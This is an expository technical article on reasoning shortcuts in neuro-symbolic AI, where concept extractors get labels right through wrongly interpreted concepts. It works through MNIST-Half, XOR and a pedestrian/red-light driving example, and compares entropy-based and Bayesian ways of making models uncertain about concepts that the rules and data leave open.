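# Making neuro-symbolic models uncertain about concepts that may be reasoning shortcuts

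## How a model can get the answer right and the concepts wrong

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. In one common design, the network identifies human-readable properties of an input, called concepts, and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into the final answer. For example, the network might detect a red light in a dashcam image, and the rule "if there is a red light, stop" then determines what the car does. People like this design because they can inspect the concepts, check the rules, and reuse either part in a new task.

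These benefits depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A model can give every answer correctly while its "red light" concept also fires for pedestrians. When a model gets the right answers from concepts with the wrong meanings, it has learned a *reasoning shortcut*. Researchers found reasoning shortcuts in some of the earliest neuro-symbolic systems, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) was the first paper to analyze them formally. The most reliable fix is to have people label the concepts by hand, but this is expensive. Some researchers have therefore turned to the more modest goal of building a model that has low confidence in exactly those concepts whose meaning its training did not determine.

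### Two steps and one label

Most work on shortcuts concerns *neuro-symbolic predictors*, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes as having two components. The first, the *concept extractor*, is a neural network that takes an input x, such as an image, and gives a probability to every possible *assignment* c, meaning one value for every concept. If the input is a pair of handwritten digits, (2, 3) is an assignment. If the concepts are "pedestrian" and "red light", an assignment is a pair of yes-or-no values. The second component applies the *knowledge*, fixed logical rules that turn each assignment into a label, such as "add the two digits" or "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light".

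The extractor is usually unsure to some degree, so the predictor has to combine the rules with probabilities. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the assignments that lead to a given label:

P(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every assignment c for which the knowledge gives y.

Suppose the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. "Red light only" then has probability 0.72, "pedestrian only" 0.02, and "both" 0.18. All three mean "stop", so the predictor gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. If "stop" is the correct label, this probability is the *label likelihood*.

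Training adjusts the network to make the correct labels in the data as likely as possible. The usual training data includes these labels but not the true concept values, which take much more work to annotate. In BDD-OIA, a driving dataset, someone would have to fill in 21 yes-or-no concepts for each of thousands of images.

In the formula's sum, every assignment that satisfies the label counts equally. Take a picture of a 2 next to a picture of a 3, with the label 5. An extractor that puts all its probability on (2, 3) gives the label a likelihood of 1, but so does one that puts it all on (3, 2) or (4, 1). Suppose an extractor that is still learning puts 0.6 on (2, 3), 0.3 on (3, 2) and 0.1 on (0, 3). Its label likelihood is 0.9, and training will push the remaining 0.1 toward assignments that add up to 5, without favoring the correct one. The derivative of the log-likelihood is 1/0.9 with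 respect to the probability of (2, 3), and it is the same with respect to the probability of (3, 2).

More data of the same kind does not rule out reasoning shortcuts, and a different architecture usually doesn't either. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, exactly sums the probabilities of the concept assignments that fit the label. The Semantic Loss turns the same sum into a penalty on an ordinary classifier, Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, and Abductive Learning trains the network on the nearest assignment that fits the label. When the network is certain of a single assignment, all four methods predict the label that the rules give for it. As Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey, all four can therefore learn to be certain of wrong concepts that give the right labels.

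### Concept maps and confusion sets

Wrong readings are easier to describe precisely if we ignore the pixels and compare only the concepts an input shows with the concepts the model predicts. This is simple if we assume that each input shows exactly one true assignment of concepts, which a good enough observer could read off, and that each assignment leads to exactly one label. Both assumptions hold for clean digit images, but the first fails when a dashcam's view of the road is partly blocked.

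Under these assumptions a confident extractor amounts to a function α from the true assignment to the predicted one. This function is a *concept map*. If the network reads every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2, its concept map sends (2, 3) to (3, 2). A concept map is *consistent* if it gives the right label on all the training data, that is, if

K(α(g)) = K(g) for every true assignment g that occurs in training,

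where K stands for the knowledge. The identity map, which leaves every assignment as it is, is always consistent, and it is the one the designer wants. Every other consistent map gives at least one concept the wrong meaning, and is a reasoning shortcut.

The *confusion set* of a true assignment is the set of results from applying every consistent map to it. The term comes from *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025). If the set has one member, the rules and data determine how the model must read that assignment. If it has several, the training labels fit each of them equally well.

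The smallest interesting case has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and a label that is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match (the XOR rule). If the same network reads both images, two maps are consistent with the labels, the identity and the map that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere. The true assignment (0, 1) therefore has the confusion set {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, and (0, 0) has {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. Van Krieken and colleagues trained the same network on this task 20 times from different starting points, and all 20 runs learned to predict the labels. Eleven runs read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, while the other nine read the digits correctly. This is about the split one would expect by chance, and label accuracy could not be used to tell which reading a run had learned.

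### MNIST-Half, worked through

A slightly larger task shows some concepts settled and others open, and researchers have used it often for that reason. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. MNIST-Half uses only the digits 0 to 4, always in pairs, with the sum as the label, and the training set contains only four sums:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

One network reads both images, so a digit gets the same reading on the left as on the right. The concept map then comes down to five numbers. Write φ(0) for the value the network assigns to an image of a 0, φ(1) for the value it assigns to an image of a 1, and so on up to φ(4). Each must lie between 0 and 4, and to get the training labels right they must satisfy:

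- φ(0) + φ(0) = 0
- φ(0) + φ(1) = 1
- φ(2) + φ(3) = 5
- φ(2) + φ(4) = 6

The first equation gives φ(0) = 0, and the second then gives φ(1) = 1. The remaining two equations have three unknowns, but φ(2) determines the other two, since φ(3) = 5 − φ(2) and φ(4) = 6 − φ(2). φ(2) can't be 0 or 1, because φ(4) would then be 6 or 5, which the network can't output. That leaves 2, 3 and 4, each of which gives one complete solution.

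| | Intended reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image of a 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image of a 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Image of a 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Image of a 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer to 2 + 3 (in training) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer to 2 + 4 (in training) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer to 3 + 4 (not in training) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer to 2 + 2 (not in training) | 4 | 6 | 8 |

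So three maps are consistent, and two of them are shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) list the same three solutions in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, and their logic solver also counted two shortcuts. Shortcut A reads a 2 as one too high and a 3 or a 4 as one too low. Shortcut B shifts them in the same directions by two. Every training sum that contains a 3 or a 4 also contains exactly one 2, so the errors always cancel.

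The confusion sets follow from the table. The sets for (0, 0) and (0, 1) each contain only the pair itself. The set for (2, 3) is {(2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1)}, and the set for (2, 4) is {(2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2)}. The pair (1, 4) also adds up to 5, but it is not in the set for (2, 3) because a network that reads a 2 as a 1 would have to read a 4 as a 5 to get 2 + 4 right. A confusion set therefore depends on all of the training data, unlike the label likelihood of a single example.

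The cancellation fails on sums outside the training set. Five digits make 15 pairs if order is ignored, so 11 pairs do not occur in training, and a network with either shortcut gets only one of these right, 1 + 1. Consistent with this, *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports results for DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks trained on MNIST-Half. On the kinds of sum seen in training, all three reached a label accuracy of at least 90% but read only about 43% of the digits correctly. On the unseen sums, their label accuracy was barely above zero.

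That paper, which introduced an ensemble method called bears, is slightly inconsistent about this task. The main text states that the data settle only the meaning of the digit 0, while the appendix states that shortcuts leave both 0 and 1 unaffected. The equations support the appendix, since every consistent map reads an image of a 1 as a 1. The main text may be referring to the uncertainty the paper plots for each output value, which is the network's uncertainty about that value averaged over all images. Under shortcut B, an image of a 3 is read as a 1, so a prediction of 1 can be wrong. A model that weighs all three maps will therefore be unsure about the value 1 whenever it is given a 3. The value 0 avoids this problem because every consistent map assigns it only to images of a 0.

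Three features of the task produce the shortcuts, and changing any one of them changes the count.

Whether a task has shortcuts depends first on the training data. In the full version of the addition task, with digits 0 to 9 and every pair present, training includes each digit added to itself. Let φ(c) be the digit that a network assigns to images of c. If the network reads both images the same way, it must satisfy φ(c) + φ(c) = 2c for every digit, which forces φ(c) = c. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* concludes that no shortcuts remain in this case. MNIST-Half keeps only one such double, 0 + 0. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes MNIST-Half because it has shortcuts even for a network that processes the two digits separately.

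The number of consistent maps also depends on the architecture. A network that took in both images at once could treat each training pair as a separate case. It could reach the correct sum through one pair of digits for 0 + 0, two for 0 + 1, four for 2 + 3 and three for 2 + 4, which makes 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 consistent maps on the training pairs instead of three. Reading each digit separately with one shared network is an easy way to reduce the number, though here it still leaves more than one.

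Which shortcuts are possible also depends on what the designer lets the network output. Shortcut A uses the value 3 for two different digits, and shortcut B uses the value 1 for two. Takemura and colleagues confirmed with their solver that only the intended reading would remain if no two digits could share a value. Standard training does not impose this rule, and adding it does not always rule out shortcuts. In the XOR task, swapping 0 and 1 gives each digit its own value but is still a shortcut.

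### Pedestrians and red lights

The problem seen with digit sums also occurs with rules that people would write for a real car. For example, the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" has two concepts and two labels, "stop" and "go". No pedestrian and no red light means "go", and the other three combinations (pedestrian only, red light only, and both) all mean "stop". A predictor can therefore read every pedestrian as a red light and never give a wrong label. It can also read every red light as a pedestrian, or swap the two concepts.

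If the network can treat each of the three "stop" assignments separately, it can map each one to any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 consistent maps, 26 of them shortcuts. In general, a label with M assignments multiplies the number of consistent maps by M to the power M, provided that all M assignments occur in training and the network can represent any map. Adding the missing cases would help in MNIST-Half, but here no cases are missing. Even if every combination of pedestrian and red light appeared thousands of times in the training set, all 27 maps would fit as well as before, because the "or" in the rule gives all three assignments the same label.

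Confusing pedestrians with red lights doesn't reduce accuracy while the rule stays the same, but the system would explain a stop for a pedestrian by citing a red light that isn't there. The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts under another rule, such as one that lets an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. A predictor that classifies pedestrians as red lights would then drive on with people in front of it.

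### Entropy and KL divergence

So far each predictor has been certain of one map. A predictor that divides its probability among several consistent maps also gives every training label a likelihood of 1, because every assignment it considers leads to that label. It can therefore express uncertainty about the concepts without losing any accuracy on the labels. Researchers use two standard quantities to describe how a predictor uses this freedom.

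*Entropy* measures how widely a distribution p spreads its probability: H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c). It is zero if one assignment has all the probability and log n if n assignments share it equally. For the pair (2, 3) in MNIST-Half, an even split over the confusion set has entropy log 3, about 1.10 with natural logarithms, while any one of the three maps alone has entropy zero.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q. It is defined as KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log (p(c) / q(c)) and is zero only if p and q are identical. If p puts all its probability on (3, 2) and q splits evenly between (2, 3) and (3, 2), then KL(p ‖ q) is log 2, about 0.69. KL(q ‖ p) is infinite, because q gives (2, 3) a positive probability and p gives it zero.

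## What it means for a model to be aware of a shortcut

A model can be uncertain about its concepts without losing label accuracy, so a designer can aim for that uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues proposed this in their 2024 paper on the bears method. They aimed to train models whose confidence shows where a shortcut is possible, rather than to remove every shortcut. They call such a model *aware* of its reasoning shortcuts. The word describes a pattern in the model's probabilities and doesn't imply that the model has insight.

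They set three requirements:

- The model is accurate and highly confident about concepts that shortcuts do not affect, and has low confidence in concepts that shortcuts do affect.
- Its label accuracy stays high even where shortcuts exist.
- It does not depend on expensive remedies such as dense concept annotation.

Any two of these are fairly easy to meet. Ordinary training on labels takes little work and gives accurate labels, but the model's confidence in the concepts is unfounded. Annotating every concept on every image gives accurate labels and justified confidence, but takes much more work. If label accuracy doesn't matter, a network for the XOR task can give 0 and 1 a 50% chance on every image, which is the right amount of doubt about each digit. But if it treats the digits as independent, all four pairs get 25% and it can't tell "same" from "different". van Krieken and colleagues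 trained a network that treats the digits as independent to spread probability evenly over the pairs that fit each label, and its label accuracy was 51%.

An appendix to the bears paper defines a true assignment as affected by shortcuts if at least two consistent maps send it to different readings, which means that its confusion set has more than one member. Whether an assignment is affected depends on the rules, the training data and the kind of network, but not on the particular trained model. For example, a network that reads the two digits of MNIST-Half separately has only one consistent reading of (0, 1). A network that takes in both images at once could also read the pair as (1, 0), so for that network the pair is affected.

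The definition also applies to assignments of values to concepts, not to each concept as a whole. In the driving example, the car can go only when there is no pedestrian and no red light. An aware model should therefore be sure there is no pedestrian when the car can go, even though it should doubt its pedestrian concept when there is a reason to stop.

### Why the aim changed

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* proves that annotating all concepts for every possible combination of their values rules out all maps except the identity. If some combinations are not annotated, a flexible network can fit the annotated ones and predict the wrong concepts for the rest. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA allow about 2.1 million combinations, but its training set has only 16,000 images. Large pretrained models could supply annotations more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn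 in their survey that these models get even some basic concepts wrong.

Remedies that need no annotation work on some tasks and fail on others. The 2023 paper tested several on MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task that trains on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each made of two even or two odd digits. It scored the concepts by F1, a measure of classification quality, on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepProbLog scored 0.1. Its score stayed at 0.1 with either penalty alone, one for failing to reconstruct the image from the concepts and one that pushes the network to use all digit values equally often. Labels for a subset of the concepts, used alone, didn't help either. The three remedies together raised the score to 96.2. Across the three architectures tested, every combination that passed 95 included concept labels.

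Training on a second task did better in a different experiment, where networks that learned to predict both the sum and the product of two digits had concept scores above 98 in all three architectures. But someone has to find a second task that removes the ambiguity and label data for it.

Newer work weakens the argument based on annotation cost. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the network a few labelled examples of each concept and train it to use an input's similarity to those examples. They report significantly better concepts on digit tasks and on BDD-OIA. If images of different concepts form separate clusters inside the network, a few examples rule out as many shortcuts as full annotation. That condition can fail when concepts look alike. The survey lists both this method and concept supervision among the remedies that did not prevent every shortcut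 on BDD-OIA.

Awareness is therefore most useful for the shortcuts that remain after a designer has applied every practical remedy. It does not remove them, because a model that splits its probability between a right and a wrong interpretation still formally has a shortcut, since part of its probability is on the wrong one.

### Label doubt and general underconfidence

A model's uncertainty about its labels is a poor substitute for uncertainty about its concepts. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 2 percentage points for labels and 69 for concepts. On sums that did not occur in training, where nearly all its labels were wrong, the label gap was 92 points. A network with shortcut A, which reads 3 + 4 as 2 + 3, is as confident in the answer 5 as it is in its answer to any sum it trained on.

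A model that weighs the three consistent maps equally gives 7, 5 and 3 a probability of one third each for the sum 3 + 4. Its uncertainty about the concepts had no effect on the training sums, but it makes the model uncertain about the label of a sum on which the maps disagree.

Making a model underconfident in general is easier than making it aware of its shortcuts, but much less useful. Smoothing, a common technique, keeps a network from giving nearly all the probability to a single reading. It lowers confidence whether or not the task determines the concept, so low confidence no longer identifies the concepts that need attention. Smoothing also conflicts with annotation because, as the survey points out, a network cannot both fit concept labels with certainty and keep its probability spread out.

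### Four models at a green light

The driving example needs one addition before it can test the definition. The bears paper treats "green light" as a concept the model gets right, but the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" doesn't involve green lights, so it places no constraint on that concept. Suppose the car also chimes exactly when a green light is in view, and the training data record the chime. Every consistent map must then identify green lights correctly, while pedestrians and red lights remain as easy to confuse as before.

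The table shows the probabilities that four models give for a clear picture of a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light, with no red light in view. The last column applies the emergency rule, under which an ambulance may ignore red lights if no pedestrian is on the road.

| Model | Pedestrian | Red light | Green light | "Stop" | Ambulance drives on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
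| Split between pedestrian and red light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unsure of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Confident and right by luck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The confident and wrong model fails the first requirement, because it has no doubt about concepts that a shortcut affects.

The split model meets the definition because it is confident about the green light and confident that something requires a stop, but uncertain what that something is. The labels also allow a third reading, "both", which this model leaves out, but the definition requires only low confidence and does not fix how to divide the probability. Under the emergency rule, the split model's 0.5 is a warning, and it protects the pedestrian only if the designer makes the ambulance stop when the probability of a pedestrian is that high.

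The model that is unsure of everything gives pedestrians and red lights the same individual probabilities as the split model does. But the split model always expects exactly one of the two, whereas the unsure model treats them as independent and so gives "neither" a probability of 0.25. It therefore predicts labels badly: it gives "stop" a probability of 0.75 even on an empty road, so it would always stop. It also doubts the green light, although the chime determines what a green light is.

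The lucky model is the hard case for the appendix's definition of awareness. Its concepts are right, its confidence matches its accuracy, and a passenger would be safer with it than with the split model. But it is not aware under that definition, because it is certain about a pedestrian whose confusion set has three members.

The definition seems right here. The lucky model and the confidently wrong one fit the same training labels equally well, so nothing in the training justifies the certainty of either. In the XOR experiment, the runs were highly confident whether they had learned the right digits or the swap. A single lucky run looks perfectly calibrated, but over all 20 runs, concept accuracy was 45% and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 55 points. Someone who trains one network cannot tell from its confidence which kind of run they have.

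So awareness depends on both a model's confidence and the evidence behind it. If someone annotated enough pedestrians to rule out the other maps, the lucky model would count as aware even though its probabilities had not changed.

A defender of the lucky model could reply that the labels and rules are not the only evidence. A network pretrained on captioned photographs may be biased toward the usual meaning of "pedestrian", and Marconato and colleagues expect such pretraining to act partly as concept supervision. The definition ignores this bias because it treats all maps that the network can represent and that fit the labels equally. This does no harm in the XOR task, because the runs split almost evenly. The reply has some merit for a pretrained network, but measuring how strongly the network favors the right meaning would itself require concept labels.

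### Unclear images and unsettled meanings

The definition assumes that every image shows exactly one true assignment, which may not hold when something blocks the view. If a truck hides half of a traffic light, even a model that has learned all its concepts perfectly should be unsure whether the light is red. A user who sees a 50% probability of a red light cannot tell whether the truck or a shortcut caused the uncertainty.

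A better view removes doubt about what an image shows, so the car can slow down or a person can look. Doubt about what a concept means persists even in perfect weather and applies to every similar image. To remove it, someone must annotate the concept or add a rule or task that distinguishes its possible meanings.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty, though in a different setting. Its models predict concepts from text, such as the restaurant review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." Five small predictors estimate each concept, and their disagreement measures what the model has not learned (*epistemic* uncertainty). A separate output estimates how ambiguous the text itself is (*aleatoric* uncertainty). The paper proposes collecting data when only the predictors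 disagree, sending the case to a person when only the text is ambiguous, abstaining when both are true, and automating the rest.

On restaurant reviews, the ambiguity output correlated at 0.74 with how often annotators marked a concept "unknown", against 0.36 for the best comparison method. Disagreement among the predictors was a weaker signal, correlating at 0.25 with the model's errors. The predictors train on concept annotations, and the ambiguity output learns from disagreement among annotators, as it does in *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026). Neither method meets the requirement to avoid costly annotation, and concept labels would by themselves remove many of the shortcuts.

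Collecting more of the same data reduces uncertainty that comes from having few examples, but it does not resolve uncertainty caused by a reasoning shortcut, where the rules allow more than one meaning for a concept. A display for a neuro-symbolic predictor should therefore distinguish three causes of uncertainty: an unclear image, too few examples, and a concept whose meaning the rules don't determine.

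An ensemble can provide part of this without concept labels. Suppose two networks are given a clear picture of a pedestrian, and one is certain it shows a pedestrian while the other is certain it shows a red light. In a second picture, fog hides the road, and both networks give "pedestrian" 50%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the networks disagree only in the first. Disagreement is an imperfect signal, since networks can also disagree about an image unlike any they trained on. On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues also added a term to the bears objective that rewards each network for being unsure by itself. Networks trained that way may be unsure about clear images as well, which would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

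The task itself gives a cleaner signal. Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, which a designer can look for before the car processes any images. The display could then carry a permanent note that the model may confuse pedestrians with red lights, next to a separate measure of how clear the current image is. It should also show the competing interpretations together. Two separate bars, each at 50%, suggest that there may be neither a pedestrian nor a red light, even though a model split between the two is certain that the car has to stop.

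## How probability should be spread over the possible concept meanings

An aware model divides its probability among several readings of the same input, and many divisions get every label right. In their 2024 paper, Marconato and colleagues argue for the division with the highest concept entropy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each input comes from exactly one true assignment.
2. The knowledge gives each assignment exactly one label.
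3. If both of these hold, every predictor that fits the training labels perfectly is a weighted mixture of consistent maps.
4. The mixture with the highest entropy keeps the labels right and is certain about every assignment that the rules and data settle. On any one assignment that they leave open, a mixture can spread its probability evenly over the possible readings.

Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the task, and steps 3 and 4 are theorems that depend on them. An assignment is *settled* if its confusion set has one member and *open* if it has several.

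### Why a predictor that fits the labels is a mixture

Let p(c | g) be the probability that a predictor gives to assignment c, averaged over all inputs whose true assignment is g. In MNIST-Half, p((3, 2) | (2, 3)) is the average probability that the model gives to "3 and 2" over all pictures of a 2 next to a 3. The lemma at the center of the argument is that anyone can write these probabilities as

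p(c | g) = Σ ω(α), summed over every concept map α that sends g to c,

where the weights ω(α) are not negative and add up to 1.

We can build a map at random by picking a reading for each true assignment separately, with the probabilities p(c | g). The probability of building a particular map is the product of the probabilities of its readings, and we can use this product as the map's weight. For example, if there are two true assignments and a predictor reads one correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, the map that gets both right has weight 0.3. So far this only rewrites a table of probabilities, and it holds for any predictor, good or bad.

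If each input has one true assignment and each assignment has one label, exactly one label is right for each input, so the highest possible label likelihood is 1. A predictor reaches 1 only if it puts no probability on assignments with a wrong label. If a map sends some training assignment to one with a wrong label, any weight on that map puts probability on a wrong label. A predictor that reaches 1 therefore gives weight only to consistent maps, which never do this.

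*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* contains an earlier proof of this result and of its converse, that every mixture of consistent maps also fits the labels perfectly. A task with even one shortcut therefore has infinitely many perfect predictors. Some networks, such as those that predict each concept separately, cannot represent all of these mixtures.

### What the highest entropy achieves

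Marconato and colleagues then look for the mixture of consistent maps that maximizes

H = Σ p*(g) H(p(· | g)), summed over the true assignments g,

where p*(g) is the frequency of g in the data and H(p(· | g)) is the entropy of the model's readings of g.

On a settled assignment all consistent maps agree, so every mixture of them puts all its probability on the true reading and has zero entropy. On an open assignment with n readings in its confusion set, a mixture can spread its probability only over those n readings, so its entropy is at most log n. It reaches log n when, for each reading, the weights of the maps that lead to it sum to 1/n. Such weights always exist, because at least one consistent map leads to each reading. In MNIST-Half, the three consistent maps all disagree about images of a 2, a 3 and a 4, so weighting each map by one third gives (2, 3) and (2, 4) the maximum entropy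 of log 3.

This guarantee covers one open assignment at a time. Marconato and colleagues note in an appendix that raising the entropy on one assignment can lower it on another. Suppose three maps A, B and C are consistent and three assignments are open. A and B agree on the first assignment, A and C on the second, and B and C on the third, with the remaining map differing each time. With equal weights, every assignment splits 2/3 to 1/3 and has an entropy of 0.64, just below the maximum of 0.69. Giving half the weight to B and half to C raises the entropy of the first two assignments to 0.69 but lowers that of the third to zero, because B and C agree on it.

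The objective weighs each assignment by its frequency, so rare assignments have little effect on it. If the third assignment makes up 2% of the data and the other two 49% each, average entropy is highest when A has a weight of about 0.06 and B and C have 0.47 each. The model is then about 94% confident in one reading of the third assignment, although the rules do not determine which reading is correct. The mixture with the highest average entropy can therefore fail to meet the definition of awareness on rare assignments.

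The entropy in the formula is for a true assignment, but a designer without concept labels can only compute the entropy on a single image, and the two can differ. For example, a network that takes in both digits at once could read a 2 and a 3 as (2, 3) when the 2 has a loop and as (3, 2) when it doesn't. If half the 2s have loops, the entropy for the assignment is log 2, but the entropy on each image is zero. The proof avoids this problem by building the mixture from networks that each read all images of the same assignment in the same way, which makes the two entropies equal.

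### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that each input has one true concept assignment fails when part of the scene is hidden. Van Krieken and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a self-driving car that can see only part of the road. The survey by Marconato and colleagues allows for such cases by giving each input a probability distribution over true assignments.

Suppose a truck hides a traffic light from the camera, the light is red in 70% of such scenes, and the driver who produced the labels could see it. The best prediction is then "stop" with probability 0.7 and "go" with probability 0.3. "Go" requires a road with no pedestrian and no red light, so the predictor must give that reading probability 0.3 even in scenes where the light was red. No consistent map maps a red light to an empty road, so the best predictor is no longer a mixture of consistent maps.

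Part of the argument survives, because entropy splits into two parts:

concept entropy = label entropy + average concept entropy within each label.

If the predictor spreads the 0.7 probability of "stop" evenly over "pedestrian", "red light" and "both", the hidden light contributes about 0.61 nats of entropy through the label, and uncertainty about what the concepts mean contributes 0.7 × log 3, or about 0.77 nats. This split lets a designer reward only the second part, though it is incomplete because a blocked view can also hide things that don't change the label.

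The assumption that each assignment has one label fails when the rules permit a choice. Suppose the rules allow both "stop" and "go" at a yellow light, and the predictor gives each a probability of 50% when it sees yellow. If the drivers in the data stop at half of the yellow lights, reading yellow correctly fits the data perfectly. Reading yellow as red half the time and as green half the time fits equally well. But always reading it as red or always reading it as green fits badly, so a predictor can fit perfectly without being a mixture of consistent maps.

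If the drivers stop at 70% of the yellow lights, no single map is optimal. Mapping yellow lights to "yellow" predicts stops 50% of the time, to "red" 100% and to "green" 0%. A blend of 40% "red" and 60% "yellow" predicts exactly 70%. A designer might mistake the blend's uncertainty for a sign of a shortcut, when it only reflects how people drive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* proves that an optimal predictor need not be a mixture of optimal maps, and that in some tasks no optimal predictor is.

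The theorem in step 3 also assumes perfect training, which real training only approximates. Small errors do little harm. If a predictor gives the right label a probability of at least 1 − ε on every training assignment, one can choose the weights so that inconsistent maps get a total weight of at most ε, by letting the same few maps account for all the errors. DeepProbLog predicted 98% of the training-type sums in MNIST-Half correctly, so little probability was left for inconsistent maps. On MNIST-EvenOdd its label accuracy was only 71%, so the mixture of consistent maps may describe the trained network poorly.

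Entropy maximization can also raise entropy by putting probability on wrong answers. If a model may put 2% of its probability on wrong sums, spreading that 2% over the other 24 digit pairs raises the entropy from 0 to about 0.16 when the sum determines the pair.

### Equal weights and highest entropy

Even if all the assumptions hold, high entropy is only one way to choose the weights. Another is to give every consistent map the same weight. In MNIST-Half the two rules agree, because no two of the three maps give an open digit the same meaning. The rules differ when some maps agree on an open digit and others do not.

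In a simplified driving task, every scene that requires a stop shows either a pedestrian or a red light, never both, and the network must name which one. Four maps from true to predicted concepts are consistent with the stop label: the identity, the swap, one that calls everything a red light, and one that calls everything a pedestrian. If an extra rule excludes the swap, the other three remain.

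| | Weight of the identity | Weight of "all red lights" | Weight of "all pedestrians" | "Pedestrian" for a pedestrian | "Pedestrian" for a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per map | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Highest entropy | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With equal weights on the three maps, the model leans toward the right answer in both kinds of scene. Entropy is highest when the split is even, which is possible here only if the intended reading gets no weight. Marconato and colleagues use this half-and-half mixture of two shortcuts as their example of an aware model. van Krieken and colleagues leave the weights open but require every map in a mixture to have some weight, so they would not count the half-and-half mixture as aware over all three maps.

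The lean toward the right answer comes from counting the maps, not from evidence in the data. If the swap is allowed again, two of the four maps label a pedestrian correctly, and equal weights also give 1/2. The result therefore depends on which maps the designer lists, and a realistic task has too many to list. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues put the number of shortcuts at 7²¹ × 57¹¹⁴ × 280²⁸⁰, which has about 900 digits.

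A better reason for an even split is that it protects against the worst case. Suppose a model's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the true reading. If any of n readings could be the true one, an even split limits the penalty to log n, and every other split risks a larger one. This supports high entropy as a default for a model meant to warn its users. The drawback is that the model in the table no longer distinguishes pedestrians from red lights.

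### Spreading probability over everything the label allows

A simpler method gives equal probability to every assignment that produces the correct label, without using the maps. Van Krieken and colleagues train a network toward this distribution in their XOR experiments. The distribution depends only on the rules and each example's label, so it is much easier to compute than a mixture of maps.

It is also the right target in the XOR task, because the label "different" allows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the confusion set contains the same two pairs. In MNIST-Half, the target is too broad for a network that reads each digit separately.

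| True pair | Equal weight per consistent map | Equal weight per assignment with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), sum 1 | (0, 1) for certain | (0, 1) and (1, 0), 1/2 each |
| (2, 3), sum 5 | (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), 1/3 each | (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), 1/4 each |
| (2, 4), sum 6 | (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2), 1/3 each | the same |

The sum 5 allows (1, 4), which is outside the confusion set of (2, 3), so a quarter of the model's probability goes to a reading that the other training examples exclude. The row for (0, 1) is worse. A model trained toward this target would assign high uncertainty to two digits whose meaning the data fully determine, and anyone using its uncertainty to choose what to annotate would waste effort on them.

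The rules differ here only because the same network reads each digit separately. If a network took in both images at once, 24 maps would be consistent with the training pairs, and they would send (2, 3) equally often to each of the four pairs that add up to 5. High entropy, equal weight per map and equal weight per assignment would then all give each of those pairs a probability of 1/4. So a designer has to decide which maps to allow before choosing weights. In MNIST-Half, the fact that a 3 means the same on the left as on the right is good evidence, but the target in the right-hand column doesn't use it.

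### The weights as a prior

Bayesian inference offers a general way to set the weights. It gives each possible network θ a *posterior* probability in proportion to two factors:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ).

The posterior probability of a network is proportional to its likelihood, which measures how well it fits the data, times its *prior*, the probability it had before training. Marconato and colleagues describe their ensemble method in these terms. If the prior gives some probability to every shortcut, and the likelihood is close to zero for networks that get labels wrong, the posterior gives nearly all its probability to accurate networks, including those with shortcuts.

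All consistent maps fit the labels equally well, so they have the same likelihood. If two of them have prior odds of 10 to 1, their posterior odds are also 10 to 1, however many labeled examples the designer collects. Giving each map equal weight is also a choice of prior.

The usual prior in Bayesian deep learning is over the network's parameters and gives little information about what concepts mean. Its effect on the concept maps depends on which ones are easy for the network to learn. The XOR runs did not clearly favor either map.

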